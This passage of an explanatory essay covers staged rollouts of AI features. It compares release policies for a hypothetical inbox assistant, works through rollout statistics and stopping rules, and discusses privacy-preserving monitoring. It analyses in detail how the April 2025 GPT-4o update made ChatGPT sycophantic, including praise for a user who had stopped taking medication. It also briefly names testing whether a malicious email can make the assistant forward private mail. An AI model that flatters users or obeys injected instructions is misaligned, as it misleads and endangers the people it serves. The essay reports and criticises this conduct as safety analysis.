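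A preview can be much smaller. In June 2026 OpenAI gave its GPT-5.6 Sol model to about 20 partners approved by the US government (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). OpenAI said the phased release allowed more time for testing and coordination. It began the rollout to paying ChatGPT users about two weeks later, on 9 July. Twenty organisations may well find security weaknesses in that time, but their use can't show what happens when a family shares one tablet.

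With random invitations, the company selects people from its whole user base and asks each one to take part. The people who accept are still volunteers, but the company knows who refused and can check whether, for example, older people or those on shared devices refused more often. The invitations also reach people who would never have heard of a preview.

An A/B test can switch the feature on for a random share of users without asking them. This gives the most representative sample, and comparing these users with everyone else shows what the feature changed. The company can expose as few people as it likes, but those people bear the risk for everyone else without having agreed to it, and some of them will have a lot to lose. They also don't know about the feature, so they won't know to report problems with it. In Europe, a silent test on private mail would raise the same legal doubts as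 a default-on release.

An active choice at setup is better suited to a feature that has already passed its tests, because everyone sees the question and tens of millions of people could say yes within weeks. It reveals demand better than a preview does, since people who say no have at least seen the question.

### Releasing to everyone

Default-on release gives the company the largest sample but very little time to act on what it learns. In May 2026 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to draw more on past chats, uploaded files and, for people who have connected it, Gmail, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). A fault in such an update can affect a very large number of people before the company has reviewed the first complaints. Full release may be the only way to observe harms that appear at scale, such as criminals targeting the feature, but by then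 every user is exposed to them.

A company that switches a feature on for everyone can reduce the damage by leaving data retention and training off. Switching the feature off then ends most of the risk, because no archive or trained model remains. Until then, summaries can still appear on the wrong screen. But engineers have fewer records for investigating faults.

The table compares the policies for the inbox assistant with 100 million users.

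| Policy | People exposed | Harms it can find | Representative? | Consent | If the company stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented data | None | Design flaws that someone thought to test | No | Not needed | Nothing to undo |
| Donated or replayed chats | The people whose chats the company reuses | Bad answers, except very rare ones | Recent chats fairly, donated ones less | Clear for donations, weaker for replays | It can delete its copies |
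| Researchers and bug bounties | Few or none | Design flaws and attacks | No, but this matters little for design flaws | Clear | It can fix flaws before launch |
| Opt-in preview | As many as it admits | Design flaws and common mistakes | Poorly | Clear | Easy, apart from data it kept |
| Random invitations | Those who accept | Common mistakes, and rarer harms in a large group | Better, since it can study refusals | Clear | Easy, apart from data it kept |
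| Random share, not asked | As many as it picks | The same, plus differences from other users | Very | None | Easy, apart from data it kept |
| Active choice at setup | Everyone who says yes | Rare harms, some harms of scale | Fairly | Clear if the question is clear | Harder, since many people rely on it |
| Default-on, no retention or training | 95 million | Rare harms and harms of scale | Almost completely | None | Most of the risk ends |
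| Default-on with both | 95 million, plus a growing archive | The same | Almost completely | None | Copies and trained models remain |

A company can combine these. It could, for instance, run a random-invitation trial with retention off and pay a bounty at the same time.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had feedback from several of these sources when it updated GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. The update made the model overly flattering, a problem that had little to do with privacy, but OpenAI has described its decision in unusual detail.

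OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its offline tests, which use a fixed set of prompts, generally looked good, and so did a small A/B test. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that people in the A/B test preferred one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

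OpenAI also has a team called Model Behavior, which tries out each model by hand. A member of the team told the newspaper that they had found HH "off". It did too much to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Staff set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with people. The company had to weigh good figures against a few testers' unease, and it launched the update.

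According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

Some answers were silly, such as one that said a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential, but others could have been dangerous. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a case in which a user said they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT praised them for speaking their truth.

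### Did OpenAI need a full release to find the fault?

A supporter of wide release can point out that the offline tests and the small trial both missed the problem, while release to all ChatGPT users exposed it within a weekend. OpenAI partly agrees, and writes that real use helps it spot subtle changes in tone that its tests don't cover.

But OpenAI already had good evidence and overruled it. The team responsible for judging the model's manner had objected to it. OpenAI's published guidelines told the model not to be sycophantic, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. Writing on the day OpenAI published its account, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the A/B test over the expert testers.

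The facts fit this explanation better. HH flattered people in ordinary conversations, so people in the A/B test must have seen it often. They liked the flattery, and OpenAI was measuring what they liked. A larger test with the same measurements would only have made the company more confident in the wrong decision.

This criticism relies partly on hindsight. OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers have felt uneasy about an update that turned out fine. If they feel uneasy about half of all updates, a vague feeling is a weak reason to cancel one, though still a good reason to wait a few days and find out what they mean.

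The fast rollout also made things worse. OpenAI said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users around that time. If it had announced the update and limited it to 1% of them over the weekend, about 5 million people would have had the new version, and OpenAI would probably still have received the complaints.

A leak of personal data would be much harder to notice than the flattery, which users could see on their own screens and post online. The victim of a leaked summary may never connect the harm with the assistant.

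Going back to the March version didn't fully solve the problem. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that version was also too sycophantic, but OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose its gains in maths, science and coding. An A/B test can miss this kind of fault because it compares the new version with the current one, and both may have it.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B test results look good. It also planned to add an opt-in "alpha" phase "in some cases", so that interested users could give feedback before a release.

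It is unclear whether an alpha phase ever took place. No entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* up to 18 August 2026 mentions one. In September 2025 a list of "alpha models" appeared in ChatGPT, but TestingCatalog, a site that tracks unreleased features, thought this was an accident, and the list soon disappeared. OpenAI may have run alpha tests without announcing them.

There is better evidence that OpenAI changed what it measures. In June 2025, it withdrew a version of a smaller model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. For GPT-5, released that August, OpenAI still ran early A/B tests but now used them to measure sycophancy, which it also measured offline. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that sycophantic answers were 69% less common than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

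### Approval and return visits are poor safety signals

The GPT-4o case fits what experiments have found. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. It also describes two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Participants rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again, although talking to it made them less inclined to behave considerately towards others.

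Retention and satisfaction figures fail to reveal rare privacy harms because too few users are affected. Suppose the inbox assistant seriously harms 3 people in a trial of 300,000, and all three stop using it. The share of users who stay falls by 0.001 percentage points, which is too little to notice among the people who leave for other reasons, such as boredom, and satisfaction barely changes.

Companies have good reason to keep collecting these figures, since nobody benefits from an assistant that people hate. But it is dangerous for them to use the same figure to judge both a product's popularity and its safety. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Someone with that target shouldn't decide alone whether to stop a release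 that people enjoy.

### A staged plan for the inbox assistant

A *staged rollout* works well here if the company decides in advance what it wants to learn from each group. The plan below starts after the tests on invented data and keeps retention and training off throughout. The third column uses the rule of three to give an upper bound on the incident rate if a stage has no incidents.

| Stage | People | Upper bound if the company detects every incident | Upper bound if it hears of 1% | Expected victims if the risk is 1 in 10,000 |
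|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers and researchers | 1,000 | 0.3% | 30% | 0.1 |
| Invited volunteers | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 3 |
| Wider invited group | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 30 |

If the risk is 1 in 10,000 and the company detects every incident, it has a 95% chance of detecting at least one in the second stage. That stage would harm about three people, whereas a full default-on release would harm about 9,500 over the same period.

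After three months of the third stage, the bound on the yearly risk is only 1 in 25,000. To reach a bound of 1 in 100,000, the company has to run the stage for a full year or include data from later opt-in users.

The 1,000 testers should try to break the feature by checking whether invented secrets from one account appear in another, whether deletion works, and whether a malicious email can make the assistant forward private messages. The company should also ask ordinary people to read the consent screen and explain it in their own words.

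With 30,000 volunteers, the company can start counting mistakes, such as summaries that appear on shared devices or that users share by accident. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends counting near misses as well as incidents, which makes a small trial much more informative. If 100 summaries appear on a family tablet for every one that a relative reads, the company can see the problem long before the first serious case. The company should also interview a random sample of volunteers, including those who switched the feature off.

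The third stage is meant to detect rarer harms. It may also show whether the risk per person rises as the group grows, although 300,000 inboxes may still be too few to attract criminals.

### Stopping rules

The company should write down its stopping rules before the first stage. Otherwise it can explain away each incident and repeat the trial until one passes without incidents. Suppose the feature would cause three incidents on average in the third stage. A single trial of that stage has a 5% chance of producing none. If the company runs the trial three times, making changes in between that don't reduce the risk, the chance that at least one trial has no incidents rises to 14%.

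If a system fault shows one person's data to somebody else, the company should immediately switch the feature off for everyone, because the same fault could affect any user. If an ordinary mistake severely harms one person, the company should pause the release and recalculate the upper bound on the rate of severe harm. With one case instead of none among n people, the bound becomes about 4.74/n, so for 300,000 people it rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 63,000.

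Software can stop a release automatically when the reason for stopping is relatively clear. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, describes *canary releases*, in which a company gradually adds users and automatically restores the old version if, for example, leak alerts rise. Missing data should also count as a failure, because a broken leak detector may send no alerts even when data is leaking.

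People have to make the other decisions. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed system for controlling high-impact AI, requires separate security and safety approvers to sign each release. The release stays offline if any check fails, and a significant change to the model cancels the approval. For the inbox assistant, it makes sense to let any engineer on duty pause the release without permission, but to require both approvers to agree before it resumes. If a pause turns out to be unnecessary, users lose a few days of summaries. The company should also name the approvers in its records. Georgetown Law's brief on GPT-4o still listed who had authorised the release as an open question three months later.

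After the third stage, the company could offer the feature to everyone who wants it. Where the law allows it, turning the feature on by default might be reasonable later if three conditions hold. Most people given a clear active choice must say yes. The evidence must cover people like those who would keep whichever setting they were given, and the benefit to that group must exceed the highest expected harm consistent with the results. With the $5 benefit used earlier and an upper bound of 1 in 100,000 on the chance of harm, default-on fails the last condition for the worst harms, such as exposure to a violent partner. The company would need either much stronger evidence or a way to keep summaries off shared screens. Even then, it would need to ask users separately before keeping their mail or training on it.

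### Volunteers are different, and waiting has a cost

The main objection to this plan is that volunteers are unlike other users. There is little direct evidence on how much this matters for AI features. Williams and colleagues partially tested it by replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from people who agreed to publish their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT. Their estimates of misbehaviour were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent chats from ordinary ChatGPT users.

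The donated chats were therefore worse but still useful. Volunteering may explain only part of the difference, because WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024 and people now use chatbots differently. The ordinary chats aren't a perfect sample either, since they leave out Temporary Chats and chats from people who had refused to let OpenAI use their data. The missing chats may contain the most sensitive material.

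Random invitation reduces the problem, and the company can learn more by varying what it offers. Suppose 10% of one random group join for nothing, and 2 in 1,000 of them share a summary by mistake. In another group, which the company offers $20, 40% join and the rate is 5 in 1,000. The payment has brought in an extra 30%, and their rate must be about 6 in 1,000:

(0.40 × 5 − 0.10 × 2) / 0.30 = 6

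So reluctant people make three times as many mistakes as keen ones in this invented example, and the 60% who refused even $20 may make even more. The calculation assumes that the money doesn't change how people behave once they join. It also works only for fairly common mistakes, because a trial of this size would include too few severe harms to compare.

A recruited panel gives the company more control over who takes part. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe how outside testers of ChatGPT's voice mode told it "I'll miss you" when testing ended. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then surveyed more than 4,000 users and recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. Voice mode made no difference, but the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may be a result of loneliness as well as a cause, but even this small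 panel revealed a possible problem with heavy use, which would have looked like success in usage figures alone.

Even a small trial group can include a range of people. According to *ChatGPT Edu Feature Tester*, California State University, Chico, accepts volunteers to try new ChatGPT features before the rest of the campus and aims to include people from many disciplines and roles. An email company could reserve places for people who share devices or have trouble reading long messages. Paying participants brings in people who wouldn't take part for free, but a high payment can persuade someone short of money to accept a risk they would otherwise refuse. The trial should exclude people in real danger at home.

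Delaying default-on release by a year also has a cost. If the assistant is sound, the 75 million people who keep whichever setting they are given miss out on the $300 million calculated earlier. But if a flawed version would do $1 million of harm to 1 in 10,000 people a year, they would lose an average of $95 each, or about $7.1 billion in total. Waiting is worthwhile when the chance of such a flaw is above 4%, assuming the trial would catch it and it would otherwise go unnoticed for a year.

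If the company would notice the flaw within a month of a full release and could end the harm by switching the feature off, that figure rises to 34%. A company that can detect harm fast and delete the data therefore has a strong case for moving quickly. But companies rarely know that they will detect a privacy harm within a month. The keenest users lose more from waiting than the 75 million do, so the company should keep the early stages short and open the opt-in version as soon as it reasonably can.

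### Monitoring without reading people's chats

To detect incidents, the company has to monitor what the feature does, and this monitoring can itself create a privacy risk. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* warns that a monitoring log needs redaction and access controls so that it doesn't become another source of leaks.

One solution is to have software analyse the conversations and show staff only totals. Clio, a system Anthropic described in 2024, works this way. A language model summarises each conversation without identifying details, groups similar summaries and shows staff only groups that include enough different people. Software still processes every message, but employees can't browse an individual's conversations.

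Totals can reveal harms that nobody reports. In early 2025 OpenAI's investigators were looking for things like fraud and foreign influence operations, but the company wasn't yet searching chats for signs of distress. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations after GPT-5 came out and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people. This doesn't show that ChatGPT caused those signs. But a random sample of about 4,300 users would have had a 95% chance of including at least one such person, so OpenAI could have found the problem much earlier if it had looked. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reported in October that an update made with help from more than 170 mental health experts had cut inadequate responses by 65 to 80%.

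Very rare harms are harder to detect, because methods that protect individuals' privacy also hide rare events. If staff see only groups of at least 50 people, they will never see a leak that affects three. Adding random noise has the same drawback. Suppose each of 300,000 phones reports whether an incident occurred, but is programmed to give the wrong answer a quarter of the time. Nobody can tell what happened on any one phone, and the company can correct for the false answers to estimate the total. But the standard error of that estimate is about 470 incidents, which is far too large to detect 3 real ones.

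The company therefore needs a separate method, such as the planted secrets described earlier, to detect rare leaks. When a user reports a problem, the company can ask permission to look at that one summary and delete its copy afterwards.

Reporting also has to be easy for people who don't use the feature. A button beside each summary helps the account's owner, but other people need a public address where they can report that somebody else's assistant has exposed their information. The company should log each report with the model version, the default setting at the time and the number of active users, so that it can calculate the rate of reports per active user. In the EU, it generally has 72 hours to tell the regulator about a data breach that is likely to put people at risk. It should also tell the people affected what the assistant exposed and to whom, because they may need to change a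 password or find somewhere else to stay.
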